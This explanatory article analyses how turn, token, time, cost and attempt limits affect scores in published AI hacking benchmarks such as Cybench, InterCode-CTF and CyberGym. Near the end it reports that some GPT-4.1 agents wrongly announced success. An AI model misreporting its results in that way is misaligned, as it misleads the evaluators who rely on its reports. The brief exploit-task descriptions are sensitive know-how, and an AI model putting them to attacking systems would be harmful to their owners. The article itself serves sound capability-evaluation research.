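# Token, turn and time limits in published cyber evaluations of frontier AI models

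## How limits work in a test of an AI model's hacking ability

Cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. University researchers publish some as benchmarks, AI developers run others on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run tests. Developers and governments use the results to judge how much a model would help an attacker. The model gets a limited number of turns, tokens, dollars or hours for each task, and its score depends on that limit as well as on its ability.

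Some limit is hard to avoid. A model can get stuck on a task that it has no realistic prospect of finishing, and a single command on the test machine can hang indefinitely. In AISI's *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual of the institute's open-source testing program Inspect, AISI therefore advises evaluators to cap some combination of time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. Evaluators choose very different caps. *CT0* (2026) reports hacking scores from one attempt of at most five steps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use data from AISI attempts of up to 100 million tokens. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, about three quarters of an English word.)

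### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so to let it hack anything, the evaluator runs it in a loop inside a program called a scaffold. The model receives a description of the task and a set of tools, typically including a command line on an isolated machine. It replies with a command, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the longer conversation and replies again. A model running in such a loop is called an agent, and one pass through the loop is called a turn, or a "step" or "iteration" in some papers.

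Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) write the loop between model and environment as two equations in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*. At turn t, the model M maps the history hₜ (the task description, earlier replies and earlier tool outputs) to a reply, yₜ = M(hₜ). If the reply contains a tool call aₜ, the environment E executes it and returns an observation, oₜ₊₁ = E(aₜ), which joins the history for the next turn. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the history again each time.

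An attempt is one run at a task from a fresh start. It can end in success or at a limit, but the model can also end it by replying without a tool call, for example to declare that further progress is infeasible. A high limit therefore does not guarantee a long attempt. Kang and colleagues gave two models 2,000 turns per attempt on a benchmark where such a reply ends the run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 stopped itself before the turns ran out in 96.7% of its runs, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro in 92.7%. In some scaffolds, such a reply does not end the run. AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes Inspect's standard agent, which runs in a loop until the model calls a "submit" tool. If the model stops using tools without submitting, it gets a message encouraging it to continue.

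### The kinds of task

The simplest common format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained puzzle that the agent solves by finding a secret string called the flag. The public benchmark Cybench has 40 of these tasks. AISI's own suite has 71, in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

Other tests use flaws in real software. In CyberGym, which covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 projects, the agent has to reproduce a flaw by writing an input that crashes the program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) stresses that a crash is still some way short of an attack. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and credits 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) also tests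 exploit building, on 898 vulnerabilities. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into unauthorised code execution, which it proves by reading a flag that no legitimate route can reach.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps across several machines. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, and the full attack takes 32 steps, including stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates in *More compute, more capability* that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the full attack.

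Tasks that take people longer also use more tokens. AISI compared its own CTFs with software tasks from the evaluation group METR and found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. Token use varies widely around this trend, but a fixed token budget still cuts off the longest tasks first and leaves short ones unaffected.

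### The kinds of limit

| Limit | What it counts | What happens when the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Context cap | Text the model may read or write in a single call | The attempt ends, or the scaffold drops or summarises older history |
| Turn limit | Model replies in one attempt | The attempt ends |
| Total-token budget | Input, output and reasoning tokens over all calls in one attempt | The attempt ends |
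| Cost cap | Dollars: tokens multiplied by the provider's prices | The attempt ends |
| Timeout on a command | Clock time for one tool call | The command stops, the model sees an error and may carry on |
| Timeout on an attempt | Clock time from start to finish | The attempt ends |
| Number of attempts | Fresh starts at the same task | The evaluator averages the results or credits the best one |

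When an attempt reaches a limit, Inspect ends it early and scores whatever the agent has produced, rather than recording a technical error. AISI notes that the result is then nearly always "incorrect". Some tests give partial credit for work done before the limit. Lee and Brumley's agent keeps credit for every capability it demonstrated before the turns ran out, and the score on The Last Ones is the share of the 32 steps completed.

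Limits with similar names can measure different things. A "token limit" may be a cap on the context of each call or a budget for the whole attempt, and the two can differ by a factor of a thousand. A message limit is tighter than a turn limit with the same number, because a turn in which the model uses a tool produces at least two messages, the model's reply and the tool's output. With two opening messages and one tool call per turn, a limit of 30 messages allows 14 turns. Inspect also distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes waits such as delays caused by an overloaded model provider.

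A submission is different from an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within one attempt, and the model keeps its history and files after each submission. A new attempt starts without that history or those files.

Evaluators often set several limits at once. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which the agent must find, trigger and repair a flaw, stopped every attempt at $10 or 90 minutes, whichever came first. Raising one limit has no effect if another ends the attempt first.

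### Why turns, tokens, hours and dollars do not convert neatly

Suppose the task description is p tokens long and each turn adds d tokens to the history. The model reads p tokens on the first turn, p + d on the second, p + 2d on the third, and so on. Over n turns the total input is

np + dn(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. If p = 2,000 and d = 1,000, 15 turns use 135,000 tokens and 100 turns use 5.15 million, which is 38 times as many tokens for under seven times as many turns. A budget of 2.5 million tokens ends the attempt after about 69 turns, and doubling the budget allows only about 29 more. These totals leave out the tokens that the model writes, which add little here unless it reasons at great length. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, reports the same pattern in real agents, whose token use often grew more than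 proportionally when the message limit rose from 15 to 30 and then to 50.

The history eventually fills the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the agent in the example fills it at turn 199, after using about 20 million tokens in total. Without some way of shortening the history, the agent could not use up a budget of 50 million tokens.

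The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older history with a summary and the attempt continues. Inspect does this by default when the input reaches 90% of the window, and AISI's *Compaction* also describes cruder variants that delete old tool outputs or discard the oldest messages. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. If each summary at that threshold brings the example agent back to 7,000 tokens, the average turn uses about 68,000 tokens however long the attempt lasts, so total use again grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. A thousand turns use about 68 million tokens instead of 502 million. However, Kang and colleagues found that summaries sometimes described a step as impossible when the agent had simply not achieved it, and that agents restarting from such a summary gave up sooner.

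McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens models use within published turn and time limits. For each of their own recorded attempts, they counted the tokens used by the point where a limit would have applied, then averaged the counts for each model and took the median across models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. That is 34 times the tokens for five times the turns, more than the formula gives, which suggests that later turns added more text than early ones. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 10 minutes came to about 1 million tokens and 3.3 hours to about 7.3 million. These figures come from software tasks and one scaffold, so they are only a rough guide for hacking.

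Evaluations do not always count tokens the same way. When a scaffold sends the same history again, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less for it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a budget of 5 million tokens in which this cached input counts one-tenth as much as new input, and output counts twice as much as new input. If all the repeated text in the 100-turn example comes from the cache, its 5.15 million input tokens count as about 0.6 million under that rule. Inspect lets the evaluator count output alone or give input and output different weights, but its formulas do not distinguish cached input from new input.

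The exchange rates also differ from model to model:

- **Turns into dollars.** Lee and Brumley allowed every model 300 turns. Output per turn varied about threefold, and the average attempt cost between $0.77 for MiniMax M2.7 and $204 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Prices account for part of that gap, and so does the fact that some models stopped early.
- **Hours into turns.** Under the two-hour timeout that Wang and colleagues set, models made between 54 and 444 calls per task on average. Most of this eightfold spread comes from early quitting: the model with 54 calls, Claude Opus 4.7, ran for only 14 minutes on average. Calls per minute varied much less, from about 2.1 to 5.4.
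- **Dollars into anything else.** A cost cap gives an expensive model fewer tokens. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, more than half of the attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the dearest of their models per token, ended at the $10 cap.

### The cumulative success curve

An evaluator can record when an agent succeeded, rather than just whether it succeeded within a budget. Suppose five attempts at a task each have a budget of 50 million tokens. One succeeds after 400,000 tokens, another after 1.8 million, a third after 12 million, and two fail. The success rate is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 2.5 million and 60% at 50 million. Plotting the rate against the budget gives the cumulative success curve.

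In the notation of McFadyen and colleagues, sᵢ is the final score of attempt i (1 for success, 0 for failure) and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. For N attempts, the curve at budget t is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the attempt got there within t tokens and 0 otherwise. A benchmark score at a fixed budget is the height of this curve at a single value of t. *CT0* puts the consequence bluntly: a Cybench score without a stated budget tells the reader as much about the budget as about the model. Yet budgets often go unstated. McFadyen and colleagues went through 61 published sources for five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and found no token budget in 69% of them and no turn cap in 93%.

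The limit at which models are compared can change which one looks best. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro completed more tasks than Opus 4.5 at cost caps of $1 (4.7% vs. 0.4%), $5 (17.4% vs. 11.0%) and $10 (22.6% vs. 19.2%). With no cost cap but a 90-minute time limit, Opus reached 34.1%. The researchers lifted the cap only for Opus, so the comparison is incomplete, but a reader who saw only the $10 figures would not guess that Opus could complete so many more tasks.

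An evaluator can estimate success rates at several budgets by running each attempt once with a large budget, then counting a success as a failure at any budget it would have exceeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for dollars, tokens and tool calls. The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller budget. This is doubtful when the agent can see how much remains, because it may take a different approach when it has little left. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle*, for example, could check their remaining tokens at any time.

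The method also can't show how a model would perform with a larger budget than the evaluator ran. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues test for this by scaling the gain from the last doubling of the budget to a tenfold increase. They call the remaining growth weak if the result is below one percentage point. A curve can also be flat because a turn cap or a timeout ended the attempts before the model could use the extra tokens.

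An attempt that fails at the token limit might also have failed with a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model, "Model E", hit the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but its success rate barely rose as the simulated budget grew. Model E appears to have used its tokens without getting closer to a solution.

### Several attempts at the same task

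The number of attempts is a limit as well. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p (here a success rate, no longer the prompt length) and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A success rate of 5% becomes about 40% over 10 attempts and 79% over 30.

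Those figures hold for a single task that the model has a 5% chance of solving on each attempt. They may not hold for a whole benchmark on which the model averages 5%. If a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, its average is 5%, and after 30 attempts it has still solved only 5% of the tasks. Evaluators therefore have to compute pass@k for each task before averaging. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between this case and one where every task has the same 5% chance. Shi and colleagues found that when an agent failed a task on the first attempt, it overwhelmingly failed again on an unguided second one, because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

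More attempts also use more tokens, so a fair comparison between one long attempt and several short ones gives both the same total. Token use grows with the square of the number of turns, so the short attempts allow more turns overall. In the running example, 5 million tokens allow one attempt of 98 turns or ten attempts of 30 turns each. The short attempts help only if 30 turns are enough to solve the task. On TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts did better than one long attempt only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Short attempts are least likely to be enough on a cyber range. No model that AISI tested completed the range The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 3 million each would very probably all fail.

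## Context caps and turn limits in Cybench and other capture-the-flag suites

When Stanford researchers released the Cybench benchmark in 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of its tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's strongest models solved every Cybench task it ran. Models had become far better, but the 2024 tests also had very tight limits. Reruns of Cybench and an older suite show that a score can double or triple with no change to the model.

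### Cybench's tasks and limits

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level CTF competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Sixteen are about cryptography and eight about web security, and the rest cover reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous puzzles. In the MOTP task, for example, the agent faces a login page that requires a password and three one-time codes. It has to find the password in the source files, bypass the codes by exploiting a flaw in how the page compares values, and read the flag.

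The researchers measured a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team in the competition took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. They come from real competitions rather than from anyone's judgement, but they do not measure working time. Each one belongs to the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams (4,493 entered the HackTheBox competition, which supplied 17 of the tasks), so an ordinary professional would probably need longer. The HackTheBox times could instead overstate the work involved, because Zhang and colleagues counted from the start of the whole competition and may have included hours that the team spent on other tasks.

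The agent worked under these limits:

- 15 turns per task
- 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output per model call
- a memory of the task prompt and the last three turns only
- one attempt, and one answer within it, since submitting an answer ended the run

Multiplying the first two gives a ceiling on what an attempt could use:

15 × (6,000 + 2,000) = 120,000 tokens.

AISI's largest attempts, at 100 million tokens, are more than 800 times that size. Because the memory covers only three turns, input per call stops growing, and total token use rises linearly with the number of turns rather than quadratically.

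The agent's three-turn memory could hold less than three full turns, because three replies of 2,000 tokens would fill the 6,000-token input limit and leave no room for the task prompt or command output. Zhang and colleagues partly made up for this by requiring the model to restate its plan and a numbered log of past commands in every reply, which kept its notes in view. But an agent that opened a source file on turn 2 could no longer see it on turn 6, and had to rely on its notes or use another turn to reopen the file. The log also took up more of the 2,000 output tokens as the attempt went on.

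The evaluator counted a task as solved as soon as the flag appeared in a command's output, even if the agent never submitted it, so an agent that found the flag on turn 15 still got credit.

Seven of the eight models ran with the 2,000-token output cap. The researchers raised the cap to 32,768 tokens for the eighth, OpenAI's o1-preview, because it often returned empty replies at the lower limit. The likely cause is that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, works through the problem at length before it writes its visible answer. That reasoning counts as output, so it can use up all 2,000 tokens before the model writes a command. The higher cap raised o1-preview's maximum to 581,520 tokens per attempt, nearly five times what the other models could use.

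Zhang and colleagues noticed this problem because an empty reply is easy to spot. If the cap had cut the reasoning short but left room for a command, it would have lowered the score without any visible fault. Giving every model the same cap does not guarantee an equal test, because a limit that is ample for one kind of model can severely restrict another.

### The 11-minute wall

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 7 of 40 (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o with 5 (12.5%). Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview solved 4 each, and the other four models solved 2 or 3 each. Every solved task had a first solve time (the time the first human team took to solve it) of about 11 minutes or less. Together, the models solved eight of the eleven tasks in that range. No model solved any of the other 29, which had first solve times of 20 minutes or more. The longest, for Robust CBC, was 136 times that of the hardest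 task any model solved.

A token limit could produce a cutoff like this. A straight line on logarithmic scales between AISI's figures for one-minute tasks (thousands of tokens) and one-hour tasks (millions) reaches 120,000 tokens somewhere between 5 and 20 minutes, about where Cybench's cutoff falls. This calculation is very rough, since AISI estimated human times differently and its agents kept more of their history, but it suggests that the longer tasks had little chance of fitting within the token budget.

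Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the token and memory caps by letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o keep their full history, with up to 128,000 and 126,000 input tokens per call respectively. Claude solved 15.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with the caps, and GPT-4o again solved 12.5%. Neither model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The researchers caution against strong conclusions because they could afford only one attempt per task, but if memory had been the main obstacle, the models should have solved at least a few of the 29 harder tasks.

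Retries did not help with the harder tasks either. Counting the best of three attempts, Claude stayed at 17.5% and GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, with all the extra successes on short tasks. Claude reached 20% when given web search or a full interactive terminal, but it still solved no task above 11 minutes.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of the 15-turn limit, because no reported run changed only the number of turns. The transcripts show how quickly an agent could use up 15 turns. In one attempt at Robust CBC, the agent's log lists 13 commands, nearly the whole allowance, and none of them connected it to the target server. Two hung until a 120-second timeout. In another attempt, with the interactive terminal, GPT-4o omitted the newline at the end of its commands, so nothing ran, and it took eight more turns to detect the error.

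With more turns, the first of these agents would have reached the puzzle but probably not solved it. With the interactive terminal, Claude cancelled a slow network scan, tried a narrower one and reached the Robust CBC server. It still failed the task, which requires several separate insights about how to break the encryption scheme. Even when the researchers told models which type of attack to use, none could carry it out.

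In the guided version of Cybench, the agent answers a series of questions that lead up to the flag. With this guidance, GPT-4o solved a task with a first solve time of 52 minutes. Claude, which also had an interactive terminal and three attempts, solved one with a first solve time of 2 hours 3 minutes. The token caps were unchanged, but these results may reflect a different turn limit as well as the hints. The guided version allows five turns per question, and tasks have between two and seven questions. Claude's two-hour task has five, so the agent had up to 25 turns instead of 15.

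The best evidence on turns comes from a joint test by the US and UK AI safety institutes, which Zhang and colleagues cite in their discussion of limitations. The institutes allowed 100 turns and used different scaffolds. Their best model averaged 26.5%, and they solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes. The test accompanied the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer version than the one in the Stanford experiments, so the two sets of results differ in model, scaffold and turn limit.

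Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaffolding can make a significant difference, but that the best agents lacked reasoning ability and security insight rather than the means to carry out an attack. This seems right for the hardest tasks, but less certain for those in the middle. The hardest task solved by an agent, measured by how long human teams took to solve it, rose from 11 to 75 minutes within months, too fast to treat 11 minutes as a fixed limit of 2024 models. The 75-minute result may also be too low, because 100 turns is a small allowance by 2026 standards.

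The researchers concede that their scaffold was "far from the capability frontier" and list its short memory, low token caps and 15-turn limit as weaknesses. They do not say there why they chose those values. Cost was evidently a concern, since they say they ran the full-history experiment only once because it used so many tokens.

### InterCode-CTF: the same model with more room

InterCode-CTF, a suite from 2023, allows a cleaner comparison because one team reran it several times with the same model. Its 100 tasks come from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students, and took the suite's makers an average of 3.5 minutes each. *InterCode* (2023) describes hacking puzzles as a matter of trial and error that neither people nor agents can usually solve in one go, yet the default limit was 10 turns. GPT-4 solved 40 of the tasks in the original tests.

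Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, a group that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, tested how far ordinary techniques could raise the score in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They ran 85 tasks after dropping 15, most of which depended on web pages that no longer worked.

The baseline agent followed InterCode's own design. It had 10 turns and saw only its last five commands and their outputs, with each output cut to at most 500 characters. That is perhaps 100 to 150 tokens, too few to read even a short source file in one go. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each, and 43 with ten.

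The team then loosened the limits and rebuilt the scaffold. The agent now saw its full history, with up to 3,500 characters per output, and had more hacking tools installed. It wrote down its reasoning before each command and made a plan once, before turn 12. With 30 turns and the best of five attempts, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks, up from 26 with the same version of the model. Letting o1-preview write the plan brought the total to 81, or 95%.

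Turtayev and colleagues also changed one part of the final agent at a time to see what each was worth:

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No extra hacking tools | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Older method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
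| GPT-4o-mini chooses the commands instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

The agent solved only four fewer tasks when the limit was set back to 10 turns, and three fewer with the short command timeout. Differences of this size may partly be chance, because the same agent often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next. Allowing five attempts also reduces the effect of the turn limit, because an agent that ran out of turns could try again and might take a shorter route. Still, the turn limit was clearly not the main obstacle on these easy tasks, which the improved agent often solved in one or two turns. A formatting problem that made the scaffold misread the model's commands reduced the number of solved tasks by twice as much as the 10-turn limit did.

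Early on, the team noticed that agents often found the flag but had no turn left to submit it. Raising the turn limit from 10 to 12 fixed this. Cybench avoids the problem by crediting a flag as soon as it appears in the output.

Some of the 95% may also reflect memory rather than skill. The puzzles had been public for years, and the team saw an agent produce flags that belonged to other tasks. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine tasks right, seven of them within two turns. The team took this as evidence that the training data contained part of the suite. Memory can explain GPT-4o's rise from 26 to 79 only if the extra turns and attempts gave it more chances to recall a flag, because the training data was the same in both cases.

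The previous best score on the suite was 72 of 100, from EnIGMA, an agent with purpose-built interactive tools. Turtayev and colleagues argue that their result shows such tools are unnecessary. The gap between their agent and EnIGMA is smaller than the scores of 95% and 72% suggest, because EnIGMA's score counts all 100 tasks, including the 15 that Palisade dropped. If EnIGMA's 72 successes were all among the other 85 tasks, its success rate on those would be 85%.

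### NYU CTF Bench and a limit in dollars

NYU CTF Bench draws on CSAW, a student-run competition at New York University, and is harder than InterCode-CTF. Zhang and colleagues compare one of its top-rated tasks with a Cybench task that has a first solve time of 45 minutes. They also warn that, in the suite's early results, Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

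*CTFusion* (2026) reran 180 of the suite's tasks with a limit of about $3 per attempt. It paired each of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with each of two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each pair had three attempts per task and got credit if any succeeded. An attempt ended when the agent found the correct flag, reached the cost limit or gave up.

The researchers say that they chose three attempts and the $3 cap to control costs. With 180 tasks, three attempts and six combinations, the total could still reach $9,720. Without a cap, a few agents stuck in a loop could have cost more than all the others combined. Like any cost cap, this one allowed more expensive models fewer tokens.

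As of July 2025, Princeton University's *Cybench* leaderboard listed a cost of $12.90 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run the 40 tasks, or about 32 cents per task. The CTFusion cap for a single attempt is roughly nine times that per-task cost.

### How Cybench reached 100%

The Princeton leaderboard also shows how unstable the early Cybench scores were. The same version of o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks at Stanford and 20% at Princeton, while Llama 3.1 405B fell from 7.5% to zero. Most of these figures rest on a single run, in which one task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. The leaderboard lists costs but not turn or token limits, so readers can't tell whether o1-preview solved four more tasks because of higher limits or a better scaffold. The top score at the time was 25%, by OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini.

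Scores for Anthropic's models then rose quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and safeguards published on 7 April, gives average single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, attributes this to "infrastructure constraints". A model that solved all 35 but would have failed the other five would score 87.5% on the full benchmark. Mythos Preview had 10 attempts per task and the older models had 30. Mythos Preview therefore made 350 attempts in all, and its rounded score of 100% means that it failed at most once, so luck had very little effect on the result. The models ran without their built-in extended reasoning, but had a "think" tool that let them reason between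 actions.

Accounts differ on what Opus 4.6's 100% score measured. The news site AI World reports about 100% at pass@30. That would be a much weaker result than a 100% average, because a model with a one-in-seven chance of solving each task per attempt would score about 99% at pass@30.

The table sets the main runs side by side. The summary of Anthropic's tests gives no turn or token limit for Cybench.

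| Run | Limits per attempt | Attempts per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o (Turtayev and colleagues, baseline) | 10 turns, last 5 in memory, 500 characters per output | 1 | 26 of 85 |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o with o1-preview as planner (Turtayev and colleagues) | 30 turns, full history, 3,500 characters per output | Best of 5 | 81 of 85 |
| Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Zhang and colleagues) | 15 turns, last 3 in memory, 8,000 tokens per call | 1 | 7 of 40 |
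| Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with full history (Zhang and colleagues) | Up to 128,000 input tokens per call | 1 | 6 of 40 |
| Cybench, US and UK institutes' best model | 100 turns | Average | 26.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench, three models and two agents (*CTFusion*) | About $3, no turn limit | Best of 3 | – |
| Cybench, Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Not given | Average of 10 | 100% of 35 tasks |

Better models clearly account for a large part of the rise from 17.5% to 100%. In 2024, full history, retries and even hints did not enable any model to solve the hardest tasks, and the institutes reached only 26.5% with 100 turns. But the set of tasks and the number of attempts also changed between the Stanford and Anthropic runs. The scaffold almost certainly changed too, since a three-turn memory would be an odd choice for a 2026 model. GPT-4o's threefold gain on InterCode-CTF shows how much such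 changes can add, at least on easy tasks.

The age of the tasks also makes newer scores harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues picked recent competitions so that models could not have seen the answers, and in 2024 nearly all the solved tasks were newer than the models' training data. But a model trained in 2026 may well have read some of the working solution scripts they published for every task, along with write-ups that competitors posted. The published scores don't show whether a model worked out an answer or partly remembered it.

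Running Mythos Preview with 15 turns and a three-turn memory would show how much of its score depends on having more turns and memory. Running the 2024 models with Anthropic's current scaffold and limits would show how much they could have done at the time. Anthropic has less reason to run either test now that the benchmark no longer separates its models. According to AI World, the company had already described Cybench as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its February report on Opus 4.6. Cybench is no longer among the five cyber capability tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, which include ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

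## Turn, cost and time caps in CyberGym, ExploitBench and other tests on real software flaws

CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are newer tests that use flaws in real software instead of puzzles. Unlike a puzzle, a bug in a web browser has no planned route to it, and an agent may spend dozens of turns just finding the right file. These tests therefore let the agent work longer than Cybench, which allows 15 turns. CyberGym allows 100 turns and ExploitBench allows 300. ExploitGym originally had a time limit instead, of two hours for most models and six for the strongest.

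### CyberGym's tasks

All 1,507 flaws in CyberGym come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs, feeding them huge numbers of random inputs until one causes a crash. The projects have since fixed the flaws. Most are memory errors in C or C++ code, such as reading past the end of a stored block of data.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw (median 24 words). The agent then writes an input file that should trigger the flaw. It can test candidate files on the vulnerable program, and typically tries about ten. The evaluator counts a file as a success only if it crashes the old version and not the repaired one, since a file that crashes both has probably hit a different flaw.

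In one successful run, GPT-4.1 received a description of a flaw in the image program GraphicsMagick, which did not check whether a certain block in an MNG file was at least 5 bytes long. The agent searched the source code for the function, found an example MNG file and installed a tool to view its bytes. Its first malformed file did not crash the program, but adding one byte to the file did. Many tasks are harder. Half of the codebases have over 387,000 lines, and in about two-thirds of the tasks the known crashing input is longer than 100 bytes. The researchers cite an earlier finding that security experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

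### A hundred turns and about $2

Wang, Shi and colleagues compared four agents, all running GPT-4.1, and set the limits so that each would cost about $2 per task on average.

| Agent | Limits | Commands per run (average) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 100 turns, 2,048 output tokens per call | 178 | 9.4% |
| Cybench's agent | 100 turns, 6,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per call | 104 | 9.0% |
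| Codex | 100 turns | 61 | 7.4% |
| EnIGMA | $2 | 59 | 7.2% |

Only EnIGMA had a cap in dollars. For the other three, 100 turns of GPT-4.1 cost roughly $2 on average, and a single task could cost more. At that rate the whole benchmark costs about $3,000, and the researchers offer a random subset of 300 tasks for evaluators who can't spend that much. They also compared models in OpenHands, giving each 100 turns and letting the cost vary.

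The same number of turns allowed very different amounts of work. OpenHands often packs several commands into one turn, so it averaged 178 commands per run, while Codex averaged 61 under the same cap. Cybench's agent kept the small per-turn token caps from its original tests but had 100 turns instead of 15, which raised its maximum token use from 120,000 to 800,000. It nearly matched OpenHands, so the tight token caps were apparently not much of a handicap at this level of difficulty.

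The cap on output tokens caused failures. In about 19% of its runs in OpenHands, GPT-4.1 wrote out a long input, such as a thousand copies of the letter A, when a one-line script would have produced the same file. These replies often exceeded the token limit, leaving the scaffold with a command it could not parse. Raising the output cap would have addressed this more directly than raising the turn cap, which would have given the agent more chances to recover.

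To save money, the researchers switched reasoning off for most models. GPT-5 ran at its minimal setting, and o4-mini, whose reasoning can't be switched off, ran at medium. The expanded version of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports the effect of reasoning on the 300-task subset, with the cap still at 100 turns. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 14.3% to 17.3%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 17.7% to 19.3% and that of the open-weight model Qwen3 from 2.7% to 4.7%. GPT-5 rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, moving from well behind both Claude models to ahead of them. The Claude models' gains may have been small partly because they were allowed only 2,048 reasoning tokens.

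The 2025 version tested reasoning only on Qwen3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and concluded that it helps slightly, which gave readers little reason to think that switching it off could cut a model's score by two-thirds. The best result without reasoning rose from 11.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) in that version to 17.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) in the later one. Because the turn cap and the scaffold stayed the same, that rise is due to the newer model, unlike much of the early progress on Cybench.

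### Did the cap cut off slow solvers?

The 2025 version charts the turn at which GPT-4.1's runs in OpenHands ended. Most successes came between turns 20 and 80, with a peak between 20 and 40. Nearly half of all runs ended without success between turns 90 and 100. The 2026 version replaces this chart with a similar one for Claude Sonnet 4, in which successes peaked between turns 20 and 50 and nearly half of the runs ended without success between turns 80 and 100.

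One reading is that the agent solves what it can within about 80 turns, and the remaining tasks are beyond it however long it continues. The researchers lean this way. They describe agents that used up their turns on one test file after another without getting closer, and in the 2026 version they write that the 100-step limit "offers an effective balance" because most solvable problems get finished within it. This argument is partly circular, because a task that an agent would have solved at turn 150 is recorded as a failure at turn 100, just like a task it could never solve.

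The cap may instead have stopped many runs that were slow but not hopeless. Fewer successes in the late turns do not rule this out, because many runs were still going, and even a small share of them succeeding in each stretch of turns could raise the score substantially. GPT-4.1 had 141 successes in 1,507 runs. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 runs reached the cap and that 20 had succeeded in the last 20 turns. The success rate in that stretch was 20 out of 720, or 2.8%. If that rate held for another 100 turns, about 90 more runs would succeed, and the score would rise from 9.4% to 15.5%. With only 5 successes in the last 20 turns, the same calculation gives about 25 more successes and a score of 11.0%. Both projections are probably too high, because the success rate would fall as the easier tasks dropped out. The difference between 5 and 20 successes is easy to overlook on a chart dominated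 by hundreds of failures at the cap.

Other results bear on the question without settling it:

- About 30% of GPT-4.1's runs ended early because the agent gave up or wrongly announced success. No turn cap affected those runs.
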